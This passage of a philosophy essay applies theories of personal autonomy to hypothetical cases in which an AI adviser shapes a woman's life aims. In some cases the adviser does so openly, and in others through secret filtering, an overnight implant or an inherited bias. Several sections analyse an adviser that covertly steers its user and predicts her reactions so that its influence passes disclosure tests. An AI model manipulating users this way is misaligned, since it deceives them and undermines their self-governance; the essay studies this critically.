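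Westlund (2011), in *Reply to Benson, Christman, Rocha, and Stoljar*, defends a different content-neutral test. An autonomous person holds herself answerable for her commitments, meaning she feels she owes a response when someone fairly asks her to justify them. She can defer to her husband and still be autonomous, even if she can't defend her deference. But if she treats every challenge to her commitments as really a challenge to him, she defers too deeply to be autonomous. By then, Westlund had come to doubt that answerability shows whether an aim is a person's own, since something can be part of her identity without her governing herself by it.

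### Ana's five aims

Ana's aim in the open case passes all these tests. She already knows how she came to have it, so a hypothetical disclosure would reveal little. She made extensive use of the skills Meyers describes during her weeks of argument with the adviser. Her aim would pass even if the cello would have made her happier.

The tests give different results in the hidden case. Ana says the estuary is her calling, so she passes Frankfurt's test. Dworkin's gives grounds for doubt, because Ana came to identify with the estuary partly through the adviser's replies, some warm and some bland, whose purpose she did not know. Friedman's is harder to apply, because the adviser manipulated what Ana had to reflect on but not her ability to reflect on it, and it is unclear whether this impedes reflection in Friedman's sense.

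Christman's verdict on the hidden case depends on how Ana would react to learning what the adviser had done. The aim is her own if she would laugh and feel that it knew her well, but not if she would feel handled and never want to see a wetland again, even though the adviser did the same thing in both cases. Christman can defend this result because people differ in how much steering they mind, and the test leaves that judgment to them. The harder problem is telling whether Ana accepts how the aim was formed. If she still loves the estuary after hearing the truth, she may have accepted the aim's history, or the influence may just have survived the disclosure, as it did in the autocomplete experiments.

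In the implanted case, Frankfurt's test faces what philosophers call the problem of manipulation. Suppose a hypnotist gives someone a new desire together with a wholehearted higher-order endorsement of it. She meets Frankfurt's requirements, but few people would say she governs herself. Ana's overnight procedure could have done the same. She wakes up caring about the estuary and glad to care about it, so her present state of mind may match the one she would have reached in the open case. If it does, the test's result must be the same in both cases, because it depends only on her present state of mind. But Ana already had a psychology, and the procedure changed it without giving her any part in the change. This weighs against defending the result on the ground that nobody chooses the psychology she starts from.

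Historical tests were designed for such cases. Dworkin can say that the procedure made Ana's identification with the aim alien to her. Christman's 1991 test depends on whether she would have resisted the procedure if she had watched it happen, and most people would resist having their brains altered in their sleep. His 2009 test requires that she still accept the aim after learning about the procedure. Her answer means little if the procedure also installed the attitudes she would use to judge it, which Christman's condition about distorting factors is meant to exclude. The result then depends on how Ana would react based only on the attitudes the procedure left unchanged. If she had been looking for a purpose for years, she might be grateful.

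Ana's new aim meets only half of Mele's description of an attitude that is not one's own. The procedure bypassed her control over her own mind, but the aim is no harder to drop than an ordinary one. This seems to be a strength of his account. On the first morning, the aim is something that happened to Ana. If she spends the next year free to give it up, learns what the work is like and keeps at it for reasons she can state, it becomes harder to still attribute the aim to the procedure. Westlund would put more weight on the reasons, because she thinks a person can "domesticate" an obscure outside influence by holding herself answerable for the commitments it helped to shape.

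Ana's aim in the deference case is the policy of wanting whatever the adviser recommends, and it passes most of the tests. She identifies with the policy, she adopted it knowingly, and she has nothing to resent in its history. Friedman could place it above the threshold but low on her scale. Meyers would have more serious doubts, because Ana no longer uses her skills of self-definition and self-direction. On Westlund's test, the result depends on how Ana responds when a friend asks why she is spending her life on mudflats. She might reply that the adviser's suggestions have worked out better than her own ideas, which justifies her policy in a way the friend can challenge. If she tells the friend to ask the adviser, and doesn't think the question is hers to answer, her deference is deep and the policy fails.

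The inherited-norm case should worry proceduralists most. Ana puts her husband's career first, endorses doing so, and can explain why. An adequate history of her aim would include that the adviser learned a slanted standard from its training data and would have advised her husband differently. A woman who already believes that good wives adapt may not find this disturbing. She could conclude that the adviser had learned the truth about marriage, and she would then be relying on the norm to accept the norm's own history. Paul Benson raised the same difficulty about a student who had absorbed the fashion industry's standards. A proceduralist who wants to deny that the aim is autonomous has to count the slant as a distorting factor, and needs a way to identify slants that does not depend on disapproving of the aims they produce.

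### An adviser that can predict her verdict

Christman's test was designed for influences such as parents, teachers and advertisers, who seldom know how someone would react if told everything, though a skilled adviser might. Suppose Ana could come to hold any one of 100 aims, 30 of which would survive full disclosure of how she acquired them. If undirected influences, such as chance meetings and whatever is in the news, are equally likely to lead her to any of the 100, her aim has a 30% chance of passing the test.

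Now suppose that the adviser predicts which aims would survive and leads her only towards those. Its predictions are correct for 90% of the aims that would survive and 90% of those that would not. It will therefore pick out 27 of the 30 that would survive and 7 of the 70 that would not, so her aim will survive about 79% of the time (27 out of 34). With 99% accuracy, the figure would be about 98%.

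These figures depend on the assumption that learning about the sorting would not change Ana's reaction. If she hated the idea of a machine choosing aims it predicted she would accept, all 34 might fail.

The adviser in the hidden case could raise Ana's chance of passing from 30% to 79% by changing only which aims it steered her towards, while trimming her morning reading just as secretly as before. This could be a reason to reject the test. But the adviser is also predicting Ana's own considered judgment and avoiding what she would repudiate. A friend who knows her well does much the same when he doesn't mention a job she would come to regret, and people usually call that considerate.

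Christman's defenders can reply that the reflection itself must be free of manipulation. This answers the case of an adviser that improves its results by making Ana less particular about how others influence her. If it praised her for being easygoing until 60 of the 100 aims would survive disclosure, the same 90% accuracy would give it 54 successes out of 58, or 93%. But 30 of the 60 would survive only because the adviser had changed the judgment that was supposed to test them, so Christman can refuse to count them. The reply does not apply to the first adviser, which predicted her judgment without changing it.

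The first adviser's case is compatible with the test as an account of which aims are Ana's. If she would accept an aim after learning everything about its history, including the sorting, that is a strong reason to call it hers, even if the adviser accurately predicted that she would. But the case does show that a high pass rate is poor evidence that an adviser respects her. The test gives Ana a veto over aims she would repudiate, but the adviser still decides which of the remaining 34 she meets. It could choose the estuary because it suits her or because the adviser's developers like birds, and she would be equally likely to pass the test. A more respectful adviser could use the same predictions but tell Ana which aims it had set aside and why, and let her look through them.

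### Checking the aim over time

Walsh thinks proceduralists should stop relying on non-alienation because it depends too much on the person's own view of her past, which oppression may have shaped. Walsh gives the example of a woman who buys crippling stilettos, understands the gender norms and economic forces behind the fashion, and perhaps markets the shoes for a living. She isn't alienated from her choice, so the test cannot detect the pressures that led to it. Non-alienation may also require too much coherence. Walsh describes Huda, who came to the United States as a child and combines an arranged marriage with an American idea of romance. Huda may resent parts of the process, but Walsh thinks that working through the conflict shows a high degree of autonomy.

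Walsh keeps a requirement of competence but replaces non-alienation with Westlund's answerability, which she understands as an ability to engage with perspectives other than one's own. She checks both at many moments, including when a person acquires a commitment, while they maintain it, and as they carry it into the future. A student who picks nursing after weighing other subjects may do well on both. But suppose that as a girl she was praised for nursing a sick sibling, a school counsellor steered her towards the profession, and she saw mostly women doing the job. This history reduces her autonomy but does not cancel her present choice. For that choice to count as autonomous at all, she must be able to see what options exist and connect them with her own life, values or goals.

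Walsh's view also explains how a person can choose deference. A nun may autonomously vow lifelong obedience, but her obedience stays autonomous only while she keeps choosing it, aware that she could do otherwise. Ana's policy of following the adviser could likewise stop being autonomous without any decision on her part, as she forgets what it was like to form a plan. In the implanted case, she has little autonomy when she acquires the aim but may have more each year afterwards. The hidden adviser can no longer rely on predicting how Ana would react to a disclosure, because Walsh would ask whether she can see alternatives to the estuary now, and the adviser arranges things so that she rarely does.

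This improves on asking for one verdict about the past, but it is hard to use. Walsh admits that the assessment is messy and gives no clear-cut level of autonomy for any particular choice. She also concedes that the person still has to judge the various moments herself, and that oppressive socialization may affect those judgments too. Early pressure is so common that almost everyone's deepest commitments would score low at the start, so Ana's score when she acquired the aim should probably count for less than whether she can see a way out now.

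### An adviser that reasons with her

These tests apply to an aim after a person has it. Lang (2025), in *Dropping Anchor or Chasing the Horizon?*, asks how developers should build a personalised adviser. Lang's imagined adviser models both the person its user is and the person she wants to be, and gives advice meant to bring the first closer to the second. Suppose Ana announces one February that she no longer cares about estuaries. The adviser may have misunderstood her from the start, she may have really changed, or she may be cold and tired and making excuses. Lang calls the difficulty of handling such a change of mind the Anchoring Problem. An adviser that "drops anchor" holds her to her original values and could ignore a real change of heart, while one that "chases the horizon" accepts whatever she says and could indulge every passing mood.

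Lang's answer is co-reasoning, in which the adviser and the user owe each other reasons. The adviser would ask Ana what she was thinking when she decided to stop, whether the work had ever seemed too hard before, and what was different this time. It would expect a fuller explanation for a sudden reversal than for a small change. Ana would have to justify the claim that her values had changed, but not the new values themselves. The adviser could decline to update its model of her until it heard a good explanation, but it could not overrule or coerce her. Lang expects this to guard against "value hijacking", because Ana takes part in the deliberation instead of receiving its results.

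Most of the procedural tests favour such an adviser. Ana would know how it influenced her, she would keep practising the skills Meyers describes, and she would be used to answering for her aims. Lang discusses Matthieu Queloz's objection that a personalised language model "seeks to predict what the agent must decide". Lang thinks the objection succeeds only against advisers that dictate to their users, since co-reasoning leaves the decision with the person. But an adviser can use predictions of Ana's verdicts to choose the few aims she decides between, and still leave the decision to her. To meet Queloz's objection fully, co-reasoning would have to cover the choice of options as well.

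Lang also recognises that an adviser can make its description of a person come true. Someone who thinks the adviser knows her better than she knows herself may accept a false claim about her values and then come to hold those values. If the adviser tells Ana that she has always been happiest near water, she may spend more time there until the claim becomes true. Its 90% accuracy would then result partly from its own influence. Lang thinks the danger is greatest for people who consult their adviser constantly, are impressionable or have few other people to talk to. He suggests that advisers should by default keep to text and to factual claims, worded with as little bias as possible.

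Co-reasoning helps least in the inherited-norm case, where the adviser already reasons frankly with Ana but from a biased standard. She could give honest, good answers to all its questions without either of them noticing what it had failed to ask.

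## The feminist intuition and the case against purely procedural tests

Ana's aim of putting her husband's career first passes most procedural tests, although it came from an adviser with a slanted idea of what wives owe their husbands. Natalie Stoljar thinks that passing such tests is not enough for autonomy. Her essay *Autonomy and the Feminist Intuition* (2000) named the feminist intuition and draws on interviews with women who took risks with contraception. Each step in their thinking looks reasonable, but Stoljar denies that they chose autonomously.

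### The women in Luker's study

Luker (1975), in *Taking Chances*, asked why women who could easily obtain contraceptives sometimes went without them, became pregnant when they didn't want to be, and then had abortions. The women were middle-class, seemed well adjusted, and knew how to use contraceptives. Luker argued that they were behaving rationally, because they had weighed the drawbacks and benefits of contraception and decided to risk pregnancy.

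Lee (2022), in *Normative Competence, Autonomy, and Oppression*, lists the norms that Stoljar found in the interviews. Several concern sex: women should not have active sex lives, plan for sex, initiate it, or have it before marriage. A woman who accepts these norms may find it uncomfortable each time she takes a contraceptive pill, because taking it means admitting to herself that she expects to have sex. Other norms concern fertility: pregnancy and motherhood make a woman more worthy, only a woman who can bear children is worth marrying, and it is normal to prove to a man or his family that one can. To someone who accepts these norms, an unplanned pregnancy might even have advantages.

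Luker defended the women's rationality, which depends on whether their choices served their preferences. Stoljar asks whether the preferences were their own. These questions are different because someone can efficiently pursue a goal that other people talked her into.

### Five conditions that the women meet

Stoljar compares the women with five conditions taken from procedural accounts, and concludes that they meet them all.

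The counterfactual condition is Christman's 1991 test of whether a woman would have resisted acquiring the preference. A girl whose family praises motherhood may notice that she is coming to want it and be pleased. Coherence requires a woman's preferences to fit together. She may want to avoid having a baby this year and also want to show that she could have one, but these wants are coherent if she can rank them, and the weighing Luker describes is a way of ranking them. Endorsement requires her to approve of the preferences she acts on. A woman who thinks motherhood would make her more worthy will probably approve of wanting it.

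Self-knowledge requires that she know what moves her. The interviews are some evidence that she does, though a woman explaining an unwanted pregnancy may give reasons she never considered at the time. Finally, her reflection must be free of inhibiting factors such as drugs or hypnosis. Counting a sexist upbringing as an inhibiting factor would raise the same problem as counting the adviser's slant as a distorting factor in Ana's case.

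Stoljar's argument has five steps:

1. If oppressive norms of femininity have influenced a preference, the preference is not autonomous.
2. Such norms influenced the preferences of Luker's women.
3. So those preferences were not autonomous.
4. But the women met all the conditions that proceduralists impose.
5. So meeting those conditions is not enough for autonomy.

The argument is valid, but procedural conditions may still be necessary for autonomy, and the five steps don't show what else it requires. A proceduralist can also reply that the women were autonomous because they met all the conditions, so the intuition about them is wrong. Friedman, who thinks that a woman can autonomously stay with an abusive husband for religious reasons, could easily say this. Stoljar therefore has to explain why the intuition is correct.

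Stoljar argues that the women had internalised a false norm, that pregnancy makes a woman more worthy, and so lacked "the capacity to perceive it as false." If such a woman tried to check the belief, she would ask herself what makes a woman admirable and rely on the same norm to answer. Stoljar calls the capacity these women lack normative competence, which is the ability to recognise the standards that apply to one's conduct and to judge by them.

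### Benson's student

Paul Benson described a similar failure in 1991. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his example of an eighteen-year-old college student who excels in her studies, has many friends and leads an active life. But she regularly feels bad about herself because she doesn't have "the right look", and she spends a lot of time and money on her hair, make-up and the shape of her body. She has internalized the fashion industry's idea that a woman's worth depends on her appearance.

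Benson uses the student's case as an objection to Christman. The norm is so deeply ingrained in her that she would not have resisted acquiring it even if she had watched the process closely. She would have thought she was learning from each compliment and magazine cover what makes people valuable. So the more completely a norm has shaped someone, the more easily it passes Christman's test.

Martin turns the objection into a dilemma. If the student reflects as she is now, she will accept the norm. If Christman asks instead how she would have felt without any oppressive socialization, he has to imagine someone so detached from her society that she reflects "from nowhere".

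Christman's 2009 version offers a possible solution, because it requires her to accept the norm when she reflects on it in a variety of conditions. She could think about her beauty routine after a summer of fieldwork among people who never mention looks, or at seventy, and in either case she would still be a particular person with a history. But Christman would need to say what follows if she accepted the norm in some conditions and rejected it in others. If he gave more weight to her judgment in the less sexist conditions, the test would no longer be content-neutral.

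### Bargaining with other people's norms

Sperry (2013), in *Dupes of Patriarchy*, objects that Stoljar relies on generalisations about oppressed women without looking closely at how they make decisions. Sperry distinguishes six ways a choice can involve deformed desires, meaning desires for something oppressive that a person would not have had without the oppression. She argues that a woman's autonomy depends on which of the six applies to her.

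Suppose one of Luker's women risks pregnancy to prove that she is fertile. She may believe that fertility would make her a "real woman", or she may think this is nonsense but know that the men she might marry believe it and that she has strong economic reasons to marry. Sperry thinks the evidence allows either interpretation. She also points out that some of the women described themselves simply as people who like taking risks. One stopped using contraception because the burden of responsibility kept her from enjoying sex, and Sperry regards her decision as a protest against deformed desires.

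*Revisiting a contraceptive risk-taking model*, a later study of women in the American Midwest, produced results consistent with Luker's model. But a model of how women weigh benefits and disadvantages does not settle Sperry's question, because a woman can weigh a disadvantage in the same way whether it comes from her own values or is imposed by other people's. Asking what she would do if men stopped caring about fertility would be more informative. She would still have her reason for taking the risk if she had internalized the norm, but not if she was only bargaining with men's expectations.

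Stoljar's defenders can reply that they need only one woman who had internalized the norms. As Lee notes, Sperry accepts that a few of the interviewees had. If even one of them met all five procedural conditions and still wasn't autonomous, those conditions are not enough for autonomy. But Sperry's objection does require revising the first step of the argument. Oppressive norms also influence the preferences of a woman who is only bargaining, because other people's acceptance of the norms changes the consequences she faces for defying them. The intuition is more plausible if it applies only to norms that a person has internalized. It would still apply to Ana's aim in the inherited-norm case, because she believes in the norm and isn't just bargaining with it.

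### The macho male

Lee's own objection uses Diana Meyers's example of an "unregenerate macho male" who believes that a husband should overpower his wife. He sometimes beats her to remind her of her place, and he respects himself for doing so. He learned this standard from the society around him and doesn't see that his behaviour is cruel, so he has accepted a false norm that he cannot recognise as false. If accepting such a norm is what made Luker's women non-autonomous, he is as non-autonomous as they are.

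Lee finds this implausible because the two have such different positions in society. If a woman insists on using contraception, people may take it as a sign that she sleeps around, which could ruin her chances of marrying. A man who stops beating his wife may be called soft, but he generally risks much less. Lee concludes that the man is more autonomous than the women, and that others may hold him liable for how he uses his freedom.

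The best reply is that Lee is comparing how much room each person has to live differently, while Stoljar is asking whether a particular preference is someone's own. A landowner may have absorbed his religion as unthinkingly as his servant did and still have far more control over his life. Similarly, the macho male can have a great deal of power at home while holding a standard he has never been able to judge. Denying that the standard is his own need not excuse him, unless people are responsible only for what they do autonomously. Lee considers holding him liable whether or not he is autonomous, but thinks this would leave out too much about his social role.

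The objection is still awkward for Stoljar. She wants to explain an intuition about norms of femininity, but her explanation covers any false norm that a person cannot see is false. Some people who share the intuition about Luker's women would probably not say the same about the macho male. Khader, who fears that such verdicts encourage paternalism, makes a milder comparison in *What Should Feminists Want from a Conception of Autonomy?* between a girl who has internalized the belief that women should not earn an income and a boy who has internalized the belief that he should earn one because he is a boy. Both learned their beliefs through socialization, and Khader finds it strange to think that autonomy distinguishes them. Someone who thinks that the boy's belief is his own but the girl's is not must be relying on something other than how they learned their beliefs.

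### Pursuing independence through subordination

Martin thinks the idea of internalized norms misdescribes some women who are trying to be autonomous. She calls their situation "thwarted autonomy". One of her examples is a student at Duke University who performed in violent, misogynistic pornography. The student told an interviewer that the work made her feel like a "strong, independent woman" and that she could refuse whenever she wanted. She valued control and independence and thought she had found them in this work, so she wasn't defending subordination.

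Martin's other example comes from Susan Bordo's work on anorexia. Bordo describes a culture that links freedom and self-control with the mind and men, and appetite and neediness with women's bodies. She suggests that a young woman who starves herself may be protesting against these ideas, without fully realising it, by trying to show that she is in command of herself. But the woman ends up physically fragile and preoccupied with denying her desires, which is close to the traditional femininity she was trying to escape.

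Martin explains both cases with what she calls an expressivist view. On this view, people find out what they want by acting on a vague desire, seeing what the action amounts to in their society, and adjusting it. Someone who cares about justice might start by posting about it online, decide that this is superficial, and join a campaign group. A woman who wants independence has to express it in ways that other people can understand, and a sexist society gives her few good ways of doing so. She need not have accepted that women are inferior, and she may understand very well which standards her society applies to women.

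A defender of Stoljar could say that these women are still mistaken, but about something more specific. Many people do admire thinness as a sign of self-control, but it is false that starving oneself makes one free. The woman Bordo describes may have lost the ability to tell these claims apart. This reply probably accounts for her beliefs, but it doesn't explain her protest. Someone who is half in revolt against a norm has not entirely lost the ability to see that something is wrong with it, so a defender of Stoljar should probably allow that the ability comes in degrees. Anorexia is also an illness that can distort thinking, so a proceduralist might deny that the woman is autonomous without mentioning norms. The Duke student is a harder case for proceduralists, because Martin finds no glaring deficiency in her ability to reflect.

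A slanted adviser could thwart Ana in a similar way. Suppose she told it that she wanted to take charge of her own life, and it encouraged her to run the household superbly around her husband's job. She could throw herself into this and feel more independent. She would still value independence, so losing that value can't be what went wrong.

### Why feminists have not agreed

Benson once held a view much like Stoljar's but has since changed his mind. In his chapter of Veltman and Piper's collection, he recalls a hope from around the time of Stoljar's essay that feminists' shared convictions about women's subordination would bring them closer to agreement about autonomy. Instead they divided into camps, and he thinks the divisions are hardening.

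Benson now objects that Stoljar leaves too little room for differences among women and among feminists. Some women have strong reasons to accept traditional norms, and their decisions can still be their own. He quotes Friedman's observation that traditionally subordinate lives often express "values worth caring about", which she offers as another feminist intuition. If feminists have both intuitions, they cannot settle the dispute by appealing to one of them. Benson also wants to allow that women who once accepted a norm can criticise it autonomously from within. Stoljar could reply that a lost capacity can return. Benson's early work suggests how it might, since it recommended consciousness-raising, in which women work out alternative norms together.

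Benson's other objection is that Stoljar does not take women's sense of their own authority seriously enough. A woman may regard herself as competent to answer for her actions even though she lives by a harmful norm, and Benson thinks others should respect this. He also thinks Stoljar ties autonomy too closely to "orthonomy", which he uses to mean the ability to discern what is true and good. This is the proceduralists' familiar complaint about confusing self-rule with right-rule. It has more force against the claim that the norm is false than against the claim that a woman has lost the capacity to see that it is false, since losing that capacity is a fact about her and may affect how well she can govern herself.

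Benson suggests that feminists would make more progress if they asked what they need a conception of autonomy for, and Martin makes a similar point. Some theorists want to use the concept to protect women from disrespect and interference, so they want to count as many women as possible as autonomous. Martin wants to use it to identify what is wrong with a society, and worries that a generous standard would hide some of the damage. But differences of purpose cannot explain the whole dispute. Two critics of the same society might agree that Ana's aim is not her own but disagree about the macho male, because they object to different things about the norm Ana has accepted.

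### Five explanations of the intuition

Luker's women, at least on Stoljar's interpretation, had accepted a norm with five objectionable features. It subordinated them, it was false, they could not see that it was false, an unjust social order had produced it, and holding it harmed women as a group. The same is true of Ana's norm in the inherited-norm case, if wives do not owe their husbands this kind of support. These examples therefore cannot show which feature makes people doubt that the preferences were autonomous. With an AI adviser, it is easy to construct cases that have some of these features but not others.

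Suppose that Ana's husband consults the same adviser. The same slant leads it to tell him that his work must come first and that a loving wife will adapt. He comes to expect this of Ana as sincerely as she aims to do it. Now suppose that a fault in training leads a different adviser to tell people born on a Tuesday to put everyone else's plans before their own. Luisa was born on a Tuesday, and she comes to live this way. No society has oppressed people for being born on a Tuesday, so the norm has no unjust history.

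The table gives the verdict on each aim if just one of the five features explains the intuition.

| What makes the aim not one's own | Ana restores the estuary | Ana puts her husband's career first | Her husband expects this of her | Luisa defers to everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The norm subordinates the person | Hers | Not hers | His | Not hers |
| The norm is false | Hers | Not hers | Not his | Not hers |
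| The person cannot see that it is false | Hers | Not hers, if she cannot | Not his, if he cannot | Probably hers |
| An unjust social order produced it | Hers | Not hers | Not his | Hers |
| Holding it harms the person's group | Hers | Not hers, if it harms women | His | Hers, unless many others follow the same advice |

The verdicts on Ana's estuary aim are the same in the open, hidden and implanted cases. The aim is worthwhile and subordinates nobody, so none of the five features is a reason to deny that it is hers, even if a machine put it into her head overnight. Anyone who thinks the implanted aim is not hers needs another reason, or a broader version of one of the five.

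If subordination is what matters, whether an aim is autonomous depends on the content of the norm behind it and the person's place in that norm. Ana and her husband have accepted the same norm, but it ranks her plans below his, so only her aim lacks autonomy. This explanation closely fits the original examples of femininity but does not cover the macho male. It also means that an adviser could give Ana any non-subordinating aim by any method without making the aim less autonomous.

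If falsity is what matters, Ana and her husband get the same verdict, and so do many people whose mistakes have nothing to do with oppression. Suppose the adviser convinced Ana that a serious person never abandons a project, and she kept working on the estuary only for that reason. The norm is false, since serious people often abandon projects, so on this view her persistence would not be her own. An AI system that taught only true norms could never reduce anyone's autonomy in this way, however it taught them.

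Stoljar's claim about the lost capacity makes the verdict depend on the person. Luisa's friends would find her policy absurd and tell her so, and she could easily find evidence against it. Ana might hear the adviser's view from her friends and read it in her favourite novels. Two women could therefore get the same aim from the same adviser, with only one of them holding it autonomously.

The capacity explanation could also extend to worthwhile aims. As Stoljar states it, the problem arises only when the norm is false. But a broader version could apply whenever a person would keep holding a norm whether or not it was true. Suppose the hidden adviser had filtered Ana's reading so thoroughly that she would have loved the estuary project even if it were useless. On the broader version, the autonomy of her aim would be in doubt even though the project is good.

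If an unjust origin is what matters, the developers' good intentions are no defence, because the adviser's slant came from societies that put husbands first. But injustice also produces the aims of people who fight it. Someone who devotes her life to winning women the vote would have no such aim in a society where women could already vote. Defenders of this explanation would presumably limit it to norms that help sustain the unjust order. They would also have to decide whether it is unjust for a few companies to shape the aims of millions of people. If it is, and if those aims help keep the companies powerful, even the aim in the estuary example could fail to count as autonomous.

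Harm to the group depends partly on how many women adopt the aim. When one wife puts her husband's career first, the effect on other women is small. If an adviser persuaded ten million wives to do the same, employers might start to assume that married women will not stay in their jobs. Ana's aim could then stop being her own because of what strangers had done, and she could not discover this by reflecting on herself.

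## Testing the person's capacities and self-regard

Stoljar denies that Luker's women chose autonomously partly because they had lost a capacity. Weak substantive accounts also make autonomy depend on a person's capacities or attitudes, such as the ability to tell right from wrong or a sense of her own worth. The requirement is substantive because nobody can say what counts as telling right from wrong, or as proper self-respect, without relying on some values. It is weak because a person who meets it may aim at anything, including something bad. Conversely, someone with an admirable aim may lack the capacities or attitudes that would make it hers.

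### JoJo, the tyrant's son

Wolf (1987), in *Sanity and the Metaphysics of Responsibility*, imagines JoJo, the favourite son of a sadistic dictator. JoJo grows up at his father's side, takes him as a model, and as an adult sends people to prison or to torture chambers on a whim. Nobody forces him to, and on reflection he wants to be this sort of person, so he passes Frankfurt's test. Wolf nevertheless denies that he is responsible for his actions, because his upbringing left him unable to tell right from wrong. She accepts that a person's desires must control her actions and her deeper values must control her desires, but she adds that those values must be sane. Sanity in her sense includes being able to recognise and appreciate right and wrong.

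Wolf was writing about responsibility, but Stoljar discusses her condition as an account of autonomy. Wolf also accepts a result much like the one that troubled Lee in the case of the macho male. She thinks slaveholders, and many male chauvinists of her father's generation, were less than fully responsible.

Faraci and Shoemaker (2010), in *Insanity, Deep Selves, and Moral Responsibility*, tested whether other people share Wolf's judgment of JoJo. They gave each student one of three stories, with 30 students per story, and asked how blameworthy the dictator was on a scale from 1 to 7. The dictator whose story omitted his childhood averaged 5.8. JoJo, whose country had no contact with the outside world, averaged 4.77. A third dictator had JoJo's childhood but also spent a year abroad, where he saw rulers treat their subjects with respect. He averaged 4.93, not significantly different from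 JoJo's score. The upbringing therefore reduced the blame, but no student thought JoJo entirely blameless.

Faraci and Shoemaker also point out that not knowing something is different from being unable to know it. JoJo does not know that cruelty is wrong, but it doesn't follow that he could never find out. The same is true of Ana in the inherited-norm case. If the norm about wives is false, the fact that she hasn't seen this doesn't by itself show that she couldn't.

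### An ability or a set of correct beliefs

Benson's early account also required normative competence, but tied it to the standards of the relevant area of life rather than to objective morality. For example, an accountant who understands a rule and breaks it is competent but dishonest, while one who cannot follow the rule is incompetent.

Philosophers usually class such views as weak but class Stoljar's as strong. On Lee's reading, Stoljar's normative competence requires true beliefs as well as critical reflection. If so, the condition restricts which norms can be a person's own, because nobody could hold a false norm autonomously. Wolf and Benson require only an ability, which people do not always use. But Stoljar describes what the women lacked as a capacity, and if having it were enough for autonomy, her account would be weak too.

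The difference between an ability and a set of correct beliefs matters when values come from an AI system, because Wolf treats good and bad upbringings differently. Suppose kind parents raise a girl as thoroughly as the tyrant raised JoJo, so that she could not bring herself to torture anyone. On Wolf's view, this inability doesn't count against her. Wolf (1980), in *Asymmetrical freedom*, holds that a person must be able to do otherwise to be free when she does wrong, but not when she does the right thing for the right reasons. Russell (2024), in *Deep Responsibility and “Morality”*, cites Wolf's example of a swimmer who sees a drowning child and has every reason to save it. Wolf doubts that the swimmer would be any freer, in a way worth caring about, if she could also have let the child drown.

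Wolf requires people to act for the right reasons, and having the right conclusions isn't enough for that. Her view therefore doesn't imply that an AI system could instil good values by any method without making anyone less free. Two pupils may hand in the same perfect arithmetic homework, one because she understands long division and the other because she found the answer sheet. Kind parents normally teach their daughter to understand morality as the first pupil understands long division. She learns why it is wrong to hurt people, and years later she can recognise a new form of cruelty that her parents never mentioned.

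In the implanted case, Ana wakes up wanting to pursue the project without having reasoned her way to it. She can still find out about the fish nurseries and come to care about the project for good reasons. But because she already wants the project, she will be inclined to interpret the evidence in its favor.

### Recognising a bad recommendation

One test of whether someone can see what is good, or has only received the right conclusions, is whether she could recognise a bad recommendation from the same source. Suppose that Ana's adviser in the open case recommended, in its usual friendly tone, building a sea wall across the mouth of the estuary, which would cut off the fish nurseries. Ana studied biology and spent weeks arguing with the adviser, so she would probably object. If she would have accepted the sea wall as gladly as the restoration, she was right about the restoration only because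 the adviser was right about it.

This check concerns what Ana would do, so nobody has to mislead her to apply it. The bad recommendation must have a flaw she could detect with the information she can get. Otherwise, failing to reject it would show only that she isn't omniscient. She must also be willing to accept good recommendations. Suppose the adviser made ten good recommendations and ten bad ones. A credulous person might accept nine of each and a suspicious person one of each, and neither would be telling good from bad. Someone who accepted nine of the good ones and two of the bad ones would be telling them apart much better.

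In the hidden case, Ana can judge whether each article is accurate, but the adviser steers her mainly by what it leaves out. If the same methods would have made her equally devoted to a useless project, she fails the check, even though the estuary is worth restoring. Whether this shows that she lacks an ability depends on what an ability is. As Russell explains, Wolf thinks that a person is able to do something only if she has the necessary skills and nothing prevents her from using them. Ana has the skills, but the adviser withholds what she would need to use them. Russell compares Wolf with R. Jay Wallace, who thinks a general power is enough for responsibility. For example, a professional athlete who drops an easy catch still has the power to catch. Ana is still competent by that standard.

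Wolf could still accept Ana's aim in the hidden case, because the articles are accurate and Ana loves the estuary for what is good about it. Wolf would object only if the adviser had led her to a bad aim. That may be reasonable in a theory of when to praise and blame people, but it is less plausible as a theory of whose aim something is, because the adviser would have played the same part in both aims. The check is stricter than Wolf's condition here, since its result also depends on the bad aims that Ana would have accepted.

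In the implanted case, Ana could not reject a bad aim in advance, because nobody would propose it to her, but she could reject some bad aims afterwards. Suppose a second procedure left her wanting to drain the estuary. She would still remember the fish, and might find the new desire so puzzling that she dropped it. If the procedure had also improved her judgment, she would reject more bad aims, and a theorist who cared only about competence would have to count that in the procedure's favour.

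Ana would do worse in the deference case. She adopted her policy after noticing that the adviser's suggestions worked out well, so she would probably notice if they worked out badly for a year. But she is unlikely to catch a single bad suggestion before acting on it. This may not matter much if the adviser is recommending hobbies, but it matters a great deal if it recommends that she leave her husband.

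If the norm in the inherited-norm case is false, Ana has already failed once by building her life around a bad recommendation, but one mistake doesn't prove that she is unable to do better. We could learn more from how she would react if the adviser told her husband to put her career ahead of every project of his own. If she thought this unfair to him, she would have what she needs to question the advice she received. If she answered that it is different for wives, the norm would be keeping her from making the comparison that might have led her to question it.

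### What good advice does to judgment

Research suggests that using AI systems to help make decisions can weaken the ability this check tests. *Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) discusses domain-specific autonomy, which is self-government within a particular area of skill or activity. It requires competence in that area and values about it that are one's own.

Buijsman and colleagues argue that AI systems rarely signal when they are failing. Radiologists learn that a scan will be inaccurate if the patient doesn't hold her breath, and they can see when she doesn't. An AI system's mistakes often look like its successes, so its users cannot easily tell when to rely on it. Ana might therefore miss a bad recommendation even if her own judgment was sound.

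Her judgment may also get worse. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which doctors who had relied on AI systems became less confident in their own diagnoses. Auditors who had worked mainly with support software were less able to perform audit tasks than others with similar experience. In another study, students reviewing one another's work gave specific, relevant suggestions with AI help, but wrote shorter and more generic comments once the researchers took it away.

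AI systems can also pass on their mistakes. People who had classified medical images with a biased AI continued to make more errors than an unaided group after they stopped using it. In another experiment, a writing assistant favoured one side of the debate over whether social media is good for society. Only 10% of participants noticed the slant when they agreed with it, and 30% when they disagreed. This gives reason to doubt that people would pass the bad-recommendation check, especially when they agree with the recommendation.

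Most of this evidence concerns skills and opinions, and it may not carry over to aims. But it suggests that a more reliable adviser might give Ana less reason to practise judging for herself and make her less likely to notice when the adviser goes wrong.

Losing a skill is not always bad. Buijsman and colleagues note that calculators have weakened people's mental arithmetic and that this rarely matters. A programmer may give up some ability to write code unaided if she can build more with help. These losses can be worthwhile because the skills served some further goal. Choosing what to live for seems different, since there is no obvious further goal that Ana could reach equally well by leaving the choice to her adviser. Someone who thinks the only point of choosing is to end up with a good life would disagree, and might regard Ana's judgment as a skill like mental arithmetic.

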